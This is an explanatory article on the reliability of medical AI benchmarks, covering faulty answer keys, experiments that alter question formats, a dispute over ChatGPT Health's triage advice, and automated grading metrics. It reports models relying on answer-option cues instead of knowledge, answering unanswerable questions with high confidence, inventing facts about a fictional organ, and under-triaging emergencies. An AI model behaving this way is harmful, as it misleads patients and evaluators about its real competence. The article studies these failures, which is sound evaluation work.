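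Newer benchmarks can be more realistic without using patient data. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations that 262 physicians helped create and grade. But Warner and colleagues note in their description of the dataset that a language model generated most of the conversations. Physicians can make sure that such conversations cover important situations, but it is harder to know whether the simulated users leave out the same facts as real patients do.

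Privacy is one reason for the shortage. Of the 37 medical benchmarks in MedHELM, a suite that makes more use of hospital data, 14 are private and another seven are open only to researchers with special credentials. Alaa and colleagues suggest that hospitals could compare public benchmarks with their own records and publish a score for how well each benchmark matches, without releasing any records.

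### Missing pictures and wrong answers

A benchmark can cover the right tasks and still contain bad questions. For *Medmarks*, a practising physician reviewed samples from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and CareQA (a set of healthcare exam questions) and found faults. Warner and colleagues published examples but no error rate.

Several MedQA questions refer to material that the dataset doesn't include. One is about what else a doctor would probably find in a woman whose nails are shown in a missing photograph. Another depends on a missing summary of a study. In MedMCQA, the answer options for a question about the correct blade angle for cleaning teeth are just the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D", with no text. PubMedQA's questions come from paper titles, and one doesn't make sense as a question: "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?"

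Some faulty questions can still be answered. The physician objected to a MedMCQA question on the concentration of tropicamide, a drug that widens the pupils, because the options run from 0.01 to 0.04 without units. These look like percentages that software converted to decimals, and 1% is a common strength for tropicamide eye drops. A MedQA question about a man with chest pain lacks his ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. But his pulse is fast and irregular and his blood pressure is dangerously low, so a doctor could make a good guess at the treatment. A model might get both questions right, so a count of faulty questions overstates the number of points at risk.

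Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*, did count the questions they rejected. They selected difficult questions from eight existing datasets, choosing those that fewer than half of the models they tried had answered correctly. Four medical students then checked the questions, and the team removed the 21 that at least two students considered invalid, leaving 862.

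Five of the 21 questions had a wrong answer in the key. One key gave the ninth cranial nerve as the nerve for chewing, when the correct answer is the fifth. Another five questions lacked necessary information, such as a picture of a skin condition. The other 11 were clinically irrelevant, including one about when married couples are most satisfied.

If the 21 came from a pool of 883 questions, the students rejected 2.4% of the pool, and only 0.6% for wrong answer keys. These rates are surprisingly low for questions that most models got wrong, and two examples in the paper's supplement suggest that the students missed some problems. One of them, used to illustrate reasoning in several steps, is a MedQA question about a drug's effect on the heart "as depicted with the dashed line". The graph is missing, and the team rejected other questions for the same fault.

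The second example describes a delivery worker with a fever, chest pain and a widened shadow near his heart on an X-ray. The keyed answer, a bacterium with a capsule made of D-glutamate, is correct and points to anthrax. But the supplement's explanation wrongly attributes this capsule to the pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia whose capsule is made of sugars. Experienced specialists might have caught more mistakes than four students did.

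### How wrong keys distort scores

When the key is wrong, a model loses a point for the correct answer. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key and a the share that the model truly answers correctly. If each question has four options and the model's mistakes fall evenly on the three incorrect ones, then

score = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a)/3

The second part of the formula covers mistakes that happen to match a wrong key. A perfect model makes no mistakes, so its score can't exceed 1 − e. The table shows what would happen if 3% of the keys were wrong.

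| True accuracy | Score | Share of recorded errors that were correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 77.8% | 11% |
| 90% | 87.4% | 21% |
| 98% | 95.1% | 60% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

All the scores fall by two to three points, so the ranking stays the same. The effect on the recorded errors is much larger. Nearly all of a weak model's recorded errors are real mistakes, but for the model with 98% true accuracy, most are correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong. Anyone studying a leading model's errors to find its weaknesses should therefore check the key first.

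The share of wrong keys in MedQA is unknown, but high scores limit how large it can be. OpenAI's o1 matched the key on 96.5% of a large random sample of MedQA questions. At most 3.5% of those keys can be wrong, unless o1 also matched some wrong ones, which it could have learned from its training data. Such contamination could even give a model a higher score than a perfect doctor's.

Wrong answer keys matter more in benchmarks made from questions that models fail. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and most models miss all 20 along with 80 questions that have correct keys. Questions with wrong keys make up 2% of the full set but 20% of a "hard" set made from the 100 missed questions. A low score on the hard set would then partly reflect the wrong keys and make models look worse than they are.

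Careful checking can keep the number of wrong answer keys low. For *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a set of 1,500 items on obstetrics and gynaecology, three resident physicians who had not helped to build the benchmark reviewed 100 random items. By their combined verdicts, 96 keys were correct, one was wrong and three were uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of clearly wrong keys runs from about 0.2% to 5.4%. This is narrow enough to rule out a high rate of clearly wrong keys, but too wide to distinguish between two models that both score around 97%.

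### A checklist for medical benchmarks

The broadest audit, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), scored 56 medical benchmarks against MedCheck, a new checklist of 46 criteria. The criteria cover five stages, from a benchmark's design to its maintenance after release. The audit found that many of the benchmarks had little connection to clinical practice, did nothing about contamination and neglected safety.

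More detailed figures are available for 53 benchmarks in an earlier version of the paper with the same title, by Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025). Three language-technology researchers with experience in clinical informatics gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion, and settled disagreements by discussion. These were the most common failures among those they highlighted:

| Failure | Benchmarks (of 53) |
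|---|---|
| No test of whether models can express uncertainty | 51 (96%) |
| No test of whether small changes to the input alter the answer | 50 (94%) |
| Contamination not addressed | 49 (92%) |
| Data not diverse or representative enough | 37 (70%) |
| No clear data audit or expert review | 31 (58%) |

Some of these failures are more serious than others. If nobody has checked for contamination, every score on the benchmark is open to doubt. If a benchmark doesn't test small changes to the input, that is easier to fix, because other researchers can reword the questions and run the test themselves. Ma and colleagues also criticise 28 benchmarks for not following formal standards such as the International Classification of Diseases. That could make it harder to link a benchmark to hospital records, but an exam question about a heart attack can be sound without a diagnosis code.

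Ma and colleagues based their scores only on public material, such as papers, code and websites. The 58% is therefore the share of benchmarks without a documented review, which may differ from the share with bad questions. A benchmark with an accurate answer key could fail this criterion because its creators never described how they checked it. A well-documented expert review could also earn a benchmark a pass even if it still contains a question about a missing photograph.

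## Experiments that change the form of the question

A model that can identify chlamydia as the most likely cause of a patient's symptoms should give that answer whether or not the question lists four options. Researchers can check this by changing a question's format while keeping its medical content. If accuracy drops, something in the original format was probably helping the model, such as the wording of the options or the guarantee that one of them is correct.

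### Withholding the answer options

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, once with four answer options and once without any. Without options, the models wrote their own answers, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, compared these with the answer key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The table shows the three best models and the three whose accuracy fell the most. The last column gives the average number of tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, counting both the prompt and the response.

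| Model | With options | Without options | Fall in points | Tokens per question, with and without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 | 1,620 and 490 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 | 2,620 and 1,950 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.9% | 60.0% | 28.9 | 1,890 and 990 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 | 5,730 and 530 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 | 1,620 and 180 |
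| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 | 1,810 and 210 |

Removing the answer options makes the questions harder and reveals a difference between GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus. The two models are practically tied with the options, but GPT-5.6 Luna is five points ahead without them.

Some of the drop is expected, because a model can no longer guess from a list of options. A model that could produce 50.9% of the answers without options and guessed blindly among four options on the rest would score about 63%. The models scored 82.3% with options, so blind guessing accounts for at most about 12 of the 31 points.

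Some questions also can't be answered without their options. One MedMCQA question asks only for "the true statement" about a particular baby tooth, and many statements would qualify. Nananukul and Kejriwal do not report removing such questions. The fall was larger on MedMCQA (36 points) than on MedQA (29) or MedBullets (28), as we would expect if MedMCQA has more of them. But they could explain the whole fall only if they made up about 38% of all the questions. That seems far too high, since most MedQA questions describe a patient and ask for something specific.

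Other questions have several good answers. One asks for a tool used in gene editing, and the key is CRISPR. TALENs would also be right but would not match the key. The grader decided whether an answer meant the same as the key, so it could reject a valid alternative. An independent expert, a veterinarian, reviewed 50 of the grader's decisions and agreed with all 25 rejections. With a sample that small, the true share of wrong rejections could still be as high as 13%, and correcting them would add six or seven points to the models' scores. If we allow for that and for blind guessing, about 14 points of the fall remain.

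The models may also have reasoned less on the open questions. Total text per question fell by about 90% for Qwen 3.5 9B and the two MedGemma models, the three that lost the most accuracy, and by no more than 77% for any other model. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training made the MedGemma models more reliant on answer options, but shorter reasoning could explain the same result. The token counts are only a rough measure of reasoning, because they include the prompts, and the counts for questions with options also include PubMedQA's long abstracts. Repeating the test with the same amount of reasoning in both formats would help to show which explanation is right.

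### Rebuilding questions from their options

Models may also do well because the questions were in their training data, which is called contamination. Companies rarely publish this data, so researchers have to look for indirect signs. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave each model only the four answer options and asked it to write the original question. The grader accepted a question if it tested the same knowledge as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9% and Llama 3.1 8B on 9.3%.

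A model can rebuild a question in this sense without having seen it, so a quarter is less striking than it sounds. Someone who saw only the options from the MedQA example in the first section, which include chlamydia and syphilis, might well guess that the question was about a patient with a possible sexually transmitted infection. Another language model examined 120 of the accepted attempts in two runs. In both runs, it classified 107 of them as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and it found none that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original.

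On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of those they couldn't. Leaving out the questions each model had rebuilt would lower the average score only slightly, from 82.3% to 81.0%. The 7.4-point gap may not come from memory, since easy questions are easier both to answer and to rebuild. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, the link between rebuilding it and answering it correctly almost disappeared.

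They also tested for memorisation more directly. They gave the models the first half of each of 180 questions and asked them to complete the text, with or without the name of the benchmark. The name should have helped a model that had memorised the benchmark, but it made almost no difference. Only 14 of 4,320 completions came close to the original wording.

This is good evidence that the models had not memorised much of the text word for word, but weaker evidence against contamination in general. A model could have learned from a training example that a certain combination of symptoms goes with a certain answer and still be unable to reproduce the question. The best test would use new questions, written after the models' training ended, that match the old ones in subject and difficulty.

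### When the right answer is missing

Another way to alter a question is to replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes the right choice. The model has to notice that even the best remaining option is wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' test of whether a correct answer was among five options. Bedi and colleagues made this change in a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*. The models' performance dropped significantly, in some cases by more than half, according to beSpacific's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*.

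In *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a similar change, among several others, and tested five large and three small models on questions from four benchmarks. The large models mostly kept their answers when the options were reordered, while the small ones often did not. All eight had trouble when the right answer was missing, even when "None of the above" was an option. When only the instructions mentioned that the right answer might be missing, most models responded correctly less than 40% of the time.

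Wen and colleagues used only questions that the models had already answered correctly, so the scores could only go down. If some of those correct answers were lucky, this exaggerates the effect of any change to the questions. To limit luck, they took the most common of five responses as each model's answer. They expected people to cope well with most of the changes but did not test this.

The models' behaviour may reflect a test-taking strategy rather than a failure of medical reasoning. Nearly every exam question has a correct option, so always picking the most plausible one is sensible. The same strategy is dangerous in a clinic, where the right diagnosis may not be among those being considered. The experiments show that models tend to keep using it when it no longer works.

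### An invented organ

In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) kept the exam format but removed the medical knowledge. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex and wrote a short description of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this into a textbook of about 35,000 words and wrote multiple-choice questions about it, 488 in total. The models that took the test never saw the textbooks, and because the organ is fictional, they could not have learned the answers in training.

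The models averaged 64% across the English questions and their French translations, far above the 25% expected from guessing. Two physicians each answered 100 of the English questions; both scored 27% and said they had mostly guessed.

Griot and colleagues then removed the questions and showed the model DeepSeek-V3 only the options. It scored 46.5%, compared with 70.1% on the full questions. Its written reasoning suggests how it chose its answers. In one case it preferred an option, reasoning that "highly specific answers" are often correct when the others are generic. In others it assumed that the Glianorex's diseases behave like real autoimmune diseases, or made up facts about them.

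These results show that a model can score well above chance on a medical-looking exam without knowledge of the subject. They do not show that about 64 points of a MedQA score come from test-taking tricks, because language models wrote the Glianorex questions, including the wrong options, and may have made the right answer stand out in ways that other language models can detect. Professional exam writers try to avoid this. Two physicians rated the questions very highly, but their own scores show that they could not see whatever clues the models were using. Questions about an invented organ written entirely by professional exam writers would better show how much these tricks help on ordinary exams.

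Models with higher MedQA scores also tended to do better on the Glianorex questions. Griot and colleagues think better pattern recognition may explain part of the progress on medical benchmarks. But general ability could also produce this correlation, because a more capable model probably knows more medicine and makes better inferences about unfamiliar material.

### Questions that nobody can answer

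Griot and colleagues also developed MetaMedQA, which instead rewards models for recognising questions that have no valid answer. A model earns no points for a clever guess about a non-existent organ.

*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports results for two OpenAI models. The table's figures for ordinary questions can be calculated from its other rows.

| Type of question | Questions | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
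|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,096 | 64.8% | 91.0% |
| Right answer missing | 115 | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable | 162 | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| All | 1,373 | 56.4% | 84.9% |

GPT-5.5 is much better than the small, older model on all three types, so models can improve at recognising bad questions. But it still tried to answer over two fifths of the questions that have no answer. Its stated confidence averaged 91.2% and remained high even when its answer was wrong.

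The newer GPT-6 Sol recognised only 8.6% of the unanswerable questions, although its overall score was only about two points below GPT-5.5's. On questions with a missing answer, its published scores imply an accuracy of about 73%, slightly better than GPT-5.5's. The gap on unanswerable questions may come from the prompts. GPT-5.5 had to state its confidence and say whether it needed more information, which may have made it more likely to identify a question as faulty. If so, a model's ability to decline depends heavily on the prompt, and a single figure for that ability is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used.

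### Removing and swapping images

Some medical benchmarks combine text with images such as X-rays or photographs of skin. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of journal cases. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on cases from *NEJM*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on cases from *JAMA*. The small drop on *JAMA* need not reflect a flaw in the model, because a written case can contain enough information to make the diagnosis. But it makes the *JAMA* score poor evidence that a model can read images.

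Gu and colleagues then picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many just ask for the diagnosis. Each question has five options, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on the original questions and on two altered versions.

| Version | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options in a different order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
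| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

GPT-5 did much better than chance on the original questions without the image. It may have seen these public cases in training, or some diagnoses may be more common as correct answers. When the wrong options came from unrelated questions, the advantage disappeared, so the model apparently got information from the original wrong options. With the image, the same change made the questions easier, because options that don't fit the picture are easy to rule out.

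The effect of reordering the options is less certain. Gu and colleagues interpret the 5.7-point fall without images as a sign of shortcuts, but they say that the 4.6-point rise with images may be random variation. The fall amounts to ten questions and the rise to eight, so the fall could be random too, although other leading models also did worse without images when the options were reordered.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing would be the right response for a doctor who was missing the X-ray, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers scores it lower than guessing.

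In one test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 questions with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned links between images and answers and do not properly interpret the images.

But GPT-5 did use the new images. If it had ignored them and repeated its original answers, it could have been right on at most 16.7% of the altered questions, the share it originally got wrong. It must have switched from the original correct answer to the new one in at least 35% of cases. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, but they report no scores for doctors on the altered questions, so it is hard to say how much of the 32-point drop is due to shortcuts and how much to harder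 images.

### Misleading hints

Doctors and patients often start with a first impression that turns out to be wrong. Thapa and colleagues tested whether models can recover from a wrong first impression. Just before the model began its response, they inserted a sentence saying that the answer was probably a certain wrong option, followed by an expression of doubt and a promise to think more. They used three wordings and averaged the results over their 11 benchmarks.

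| Model | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68.2% | 58.7% |
| MedReason | 50.4% | 24.4% |

The hint had no effect on o4-mini but halved the accuracy of MedReason, a small model trained on examples of medical reasoning. Thapa and colleagues trained their own version of MedReason after removing benchmark questions from its training data, so the released model may behave differently. They also found that small medical models could recover some of the lost accuracy after a little training on examples that start with a mistake.

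Hints lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 7% of its original value on reasoning questions and 4% on recall questions. GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B lost slightly more on recall, so the paper's claim that hints do more damage on reasoning questions doesn't hold for every model.

Patients' own hints are usually less direct. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how urgently ChatGPT Health, a consumer service OpenAI launched in January 2026, told patients to seek care. They added remarks from family or friends who played down the patient's symptoms. In cases where doctors considered two neighbouring levels of urgency acceptable, these remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still acceptable, so the effect was mostly harmless in this test.

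### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

The same study became famous for a different result, that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52% of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They varied the patient's race and sex, the remarks from family or friends and the obstacles to getting care, which gave 16 variants of each version and 960 responses in total. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels:

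- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor within weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

For vignettes where D was the only acceptable answer, ChatGPT Health chose a lower level in 33 of 64 responses (52%). But the 64 responses came from variants of just four vignettes about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other classic emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The 52% therefore applies to two conditions under one prompt, and it would be misleading to say that the service misses half of all emergencies.

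In a post quoted in Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering*, a member of OpenAI's health team objected that the test forced a single multiple-choice answer after one message and did not allow follow-up questions. OpenAI reran the cases without these restrictions, and the model asked for more context in over 80% of the worrying ones. A spokesperson also told Medical Economics that the service is meant for conversations in which patients can add information.

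Ramaswamy and colleagues had already acknowledged that their prompt ruled out the more hedged advice a model might give in open conversation. OpenAI's re-run supports the idea that the format changed the model's behaviour. But asking a good question is only the first step, and we can't tell from the 80% figure how often the model would have sent the patient to hospital after hearing the answer. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in the result.

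The most thorough independent re-test is *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026). They first wrote their own asthma case with the help of language models and ran it 25 times per model. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely. Two Gemini models showed the same pattern, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. In this case, the multiple-choice format made three models look much worse than they were.

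An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores the models' performance. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew that conclusion after a second experiment. In that experiment, they gave six models the 60 original vignettes in four formats, two of which presented the same facts as ordinary messages from patients. Two language models assigned a level to each free-text answer.

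| Wording | Form of answer | Acceptable level, all 60 vignettes | Emergencies given too low a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with all instructions | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Here the models looked worst when they answered freely. With the same patient's message, 50% of emergencies were given too low a level when the models answered in free text, and 21% when they chose a letter. Much of this difference seems to come from converting the free-text advice into a letter. For a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results, a typical free-text answer was to check blood sugar and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't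 check. The scale has no level for "today", so the graders often put this advice under C, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the models had to choose a letter for the same message, they chose D every time.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues caution that the letters and the free-text answers were separate responses, so some of the difference could come from a real change in the advice. They also suspect that D was not the only defensible answer for the asthma patient without test results, and the physician on their team who checked a sample of answers agreed. Ramaswamy and colleagues had three physicians set the levels independently, with high agreement, and write that no experienced clinician would delay care in the cases ChatGPT Health underestimated. One physician's dissent is not enough to overturn their judgment, but it shows that the benchmark's answer key is also in dispute.

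The re-test can't show that the original result for ChatGPT Health was wrong, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to the service in Australia and tested OpenAI's general models instead. They also used only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. On those variants, ChatGPT Health had given too low a level for one of the four emergencies, so 25% is the fairer comparison for the six models' 17% on the original prompt. With only four vignettes, the two figures are hardly different.

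Newer models have done better on other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk respiratory questions, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. These cases differed from the disputed asthma vignettes, so we can't infer how ChatGPT-5.5 would handle those.

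OpenAI's objection also doesn't affect one of the original findings. A 27-year-old patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis helpline banner in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which don't make a suicidal patient any safer. Both versions used the same restrictive format, so the format can't explain the difference.

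### From dependence on cues to harm

These experiments can isolate a model's dependence on a particular cue, provided that nothing else changes. That dependence matters more the more often the cue is missing or misleading in practice. Doctors who type a case into a chatbot rarely supply four answer options, so the drop in accuracy without options is relevant to that use. Patients often suggest their own diagnosis, so the effect of hints is relevant too. A patient's X-ray will rarely be swapped for one that matches a different answer, but a model that fails that test may also misread an unusual X-ray.

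Most of the experiments also lack a comparison with people. Two physicians did take the Glianorex test, but in only one format. Doctors use cues too, and some might do badly if an examiner removed the right answer without telling them. If doctors lost as many points as models when the answer options were removed, the loss would still reveal a problem with multiple-choice exams, but not a weakness specific to AI.

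Even a clear error in one of these tests does not show that a patient would be injured. The patient with possible ketoacidosis might not own a glucose meter, or might get a high reading and decide to wait until morning. He might also feel worse and go to hospital whatever the chatbot told him. Whether the advice would have harmed him depends on what he did next, and none of these experiments tracked what patients did after getting advice.

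## Automated scoring compared with clinicians' judgement

When a model answers in its own words, a program can't grade the answer by matching a letter to an answer key. Doctors can grade the text, but most research teams can't get enough of their time to cover thousands of answers from many models, so researchers usually use software. Some programs measure how closely the text resembles a reference answer written by a person. Others are language models that judge the answer.

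### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a generated text shares with a reference text. Precision is the share of the generated words that also appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the generated text. The F-score combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a radiologist's reference text is "no evidence of pneumothorax" and the model writes "evidence of pneumothorax". All three of the model's words appear in the reference, so precision is 1.0. Three of the reference's four words appear in the model's text, so recall is 0.75. The F-score is 0.86, although the model has reported a collapsed lung that the radiologist ruled out. The correct statement "pneumothorax is absent" shares only one word with the reference and scores 0.29. In a 100-word report, where each word has less effect on the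 score, leaving out a single "no" gives an F-score of 0.995.

ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BLEU, which *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) describes as a precision-focused metric common in translation, also checks runs of several words. If pₙ is the share of the generated text's n-word runs that appear in the reference, and N is the longest run checked, then

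BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

When we count runs of up to three words, the false report of a pneumothorax has p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 1, because every run in it also appears in the reference. Its score drops to 0.72 only because of the penalty, e^(1 − 4/3), for being one word shorter than the reference.

These metrics are still in use. The organisers of a 2026 challenge on summarising clinical cases graded the entries with ROUGE and a language model (*Overview of BioASQ 2026*, 2026).

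### Comparing meanings

BERTScore compares two texts and is meant to give credit when they express the same meaning in different words. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

BERTScore can recognise synonyms, but it can also give high scores to texts with no useful information. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the company Harrison.ai, gives examples of scoring failures. BLEU and ROUGE-L gave zero to the short but correct answer "Cervical spondylosis", which means wear in the neck. The non-answer "Cannot be determined from this image." got a BERTScore of about 0.81, close to the scores of fully correct reports. The scores of a correct report and a wrong one on the same images sometimes differed by as little as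 0.01. Harrison.ai used these examples to support its own scoring method, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

### Testing the metrics against radiologists

In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026) compared 14 versions of automatic metrics with radiologists' verdicts. A model wrote ten reports for each of 97 chest X-ray studies, and radiologists checked all 970 reports against the images. A report was acceptable if it was right about every finding the radiologists considered relevant, and 39.4% passed.

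*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) used 50 older cases with four candidate reports per case, each selected to score well on a different metric. Six radiologists had already counted the clinically significant errors in these reports. The paper also introduced RadJudge, a set of 30 cases in which a metric passes if it ranks several reports in the order that three radiologists agreed on.

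The table shows the rank correlations from both studies, where 1 means that the metric and the radiologists order the reports identically and 0 means no relation. The two studies used different formulas, so the columns are not directly comparable.

| Metric | What it compares | Correlation with acceptability (97 studies) | Correlation with error counts (50 cases) | RadJudge cases passed (of 30) |
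|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | Errors found by a language model | 0.70 | 0.62–0.70 | 10 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning | 0.47 | 0.46–0.58 | 6 |
| RadGraph | Extracted findings and their relations | 0.37 | 0.41–0.64 | 5 |
| BLEU | Runs of words | 0.27 | 0.13–0.52 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared series of words | Not tested | 0.54–0.67 | 2 |
| CheXbert | Extracted labels for findings | −0.13 | 0.18–0.46 | 8 |

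GREEN probably did best because it separates clinically significant errors from trivial ones. CheXbert's negative correlation was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to trust the metric. The reference reports are part of the problem. The radiologists found 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable by the same standard, and a model loses points for reporting a finding that the original radiologist missed.

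ROUGE-L correlated surprisingly well with radiologists' error counts but failed 28 of the 30 RadJudge cases. These cases were deliberately difficult, and they favour the metric that Baharoon and colleagues developed alongside them, which passed all 30. Still, ROUGE-L's results support the argument in *ReEvalMed* (2025) that a high correlation with error counts is not enough to show that a metric is reliable.

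Correlations also depend on which reports the researchers compare. Kontogeorgis and colleagues first averaged the scores for the ten reports on each study, so GREEN's correlation of 0.70 measures how well it identified the X-rays that the model handled badly, not whether it can pick the best of ten reports on the same patient. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) points out that reports with more findings also offer more chances for errors, which affects any comparison across patients.

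*RadEval* (2025) found that ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEU had no significant relation to the number of significant errors across all reports. But when it compared reports on the same patient, BLEU, BERTScore and GREEN were the three best metrics. On another set of 100 chest X-ray reports, *ReportQA* (2026) found that even the best metric, its own, had a correlation of only 0.45 with radiologists' error counts.

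Word overlap seems better at detecting what a report leaves out than what it gets wrong. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) tested BLEU and ROUGE-L on reports of cone-beam CT, a type of three-dimensional X-ray. Reports with higher scores tended to have fewer omissions (correlations of −0.45 to −0.48) and, less strongly, fewer incorrect statements (−0.32 to −0.36). This fits the pneumothorax example, where deleting one word reverses the meaning but leaves most of the words matching.

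### Language models as judges

An LLM judge reads the question and the answer, usually with a reference answer or a list of criteria, and gives a verdict. It can treat "pneumothorax is absent" and "no evidence of pneumothorax" as equivalent.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had five models answer 3,800 questions from German medical flashcards in their own words. Ten physicians and nine LLM judges then marked the answers as correct or incorrect. All ten physicians marked the same 200 questions. The average kappa was 0.61 between pairs of physicians and 0.71 between each physician and the majority of the other nine. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.69 against the physicians' majority, and the weakest, a small model, reached 0.33. The best combination of five judges, voting together,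 did no better than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

The physicians were more willing than most of the automated judges to say they couldn't judge an answer. The typical physician declined to mark about 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest, while seven of the nine automated judges declined at most about 0.5% of the time. The kappas exclude answers a rater declined to mark, so the physicians' kappa omits some of the answers they were least sure about, whereas Gemini 3 Flash marked every answer.

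Clinicians agree less when they rate the quality of longer texts. *MedHELM* (2025) compared a jury of language models with clinicians in rating clinical notes and answers to patients' questions. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) cite its results as an agreement of 0.47 between the jury and clinicians and 0.43 between clinicians, where 1 is perfect. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 0.47 is between the jury's average and the clinicians' average, and averaging removes some of the random variation between individuals, while the 0.43 is between single clinicians.

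Other results are less favourable to AI judges. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study of real cases in which ratings from more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators. It also describes a study in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

### Rubrics written by physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench asks the judge for many small verdicts instead of one overall grade. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria with positive or negative points. *TheraAgent* (2026) gives the scoring rule:

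score = total points for the criteria met / highest possible total

Suppose someone with chest pain asks for advice. Under the rubric, an answer earns 10 points for saying to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began, and 3 for explaining the reason in plain language, and loses 8 for suggesting waiting until morning. The maximum score is 18. An answer that says to call an ambulance and plainly explains why, but also suggests waiting until morning if the pain eases, gets 10 + 3 − 8 = 5 points, or 28%. If the judge overlooks the suggestion to wait, the score rises to 72%.

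HealthBench's judge is GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model. To test it, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether a response met a criterion. GPT-4.1's macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. A judge that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas report that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians 55% to 75% of the time, the same range as physicians' agreement with each other.

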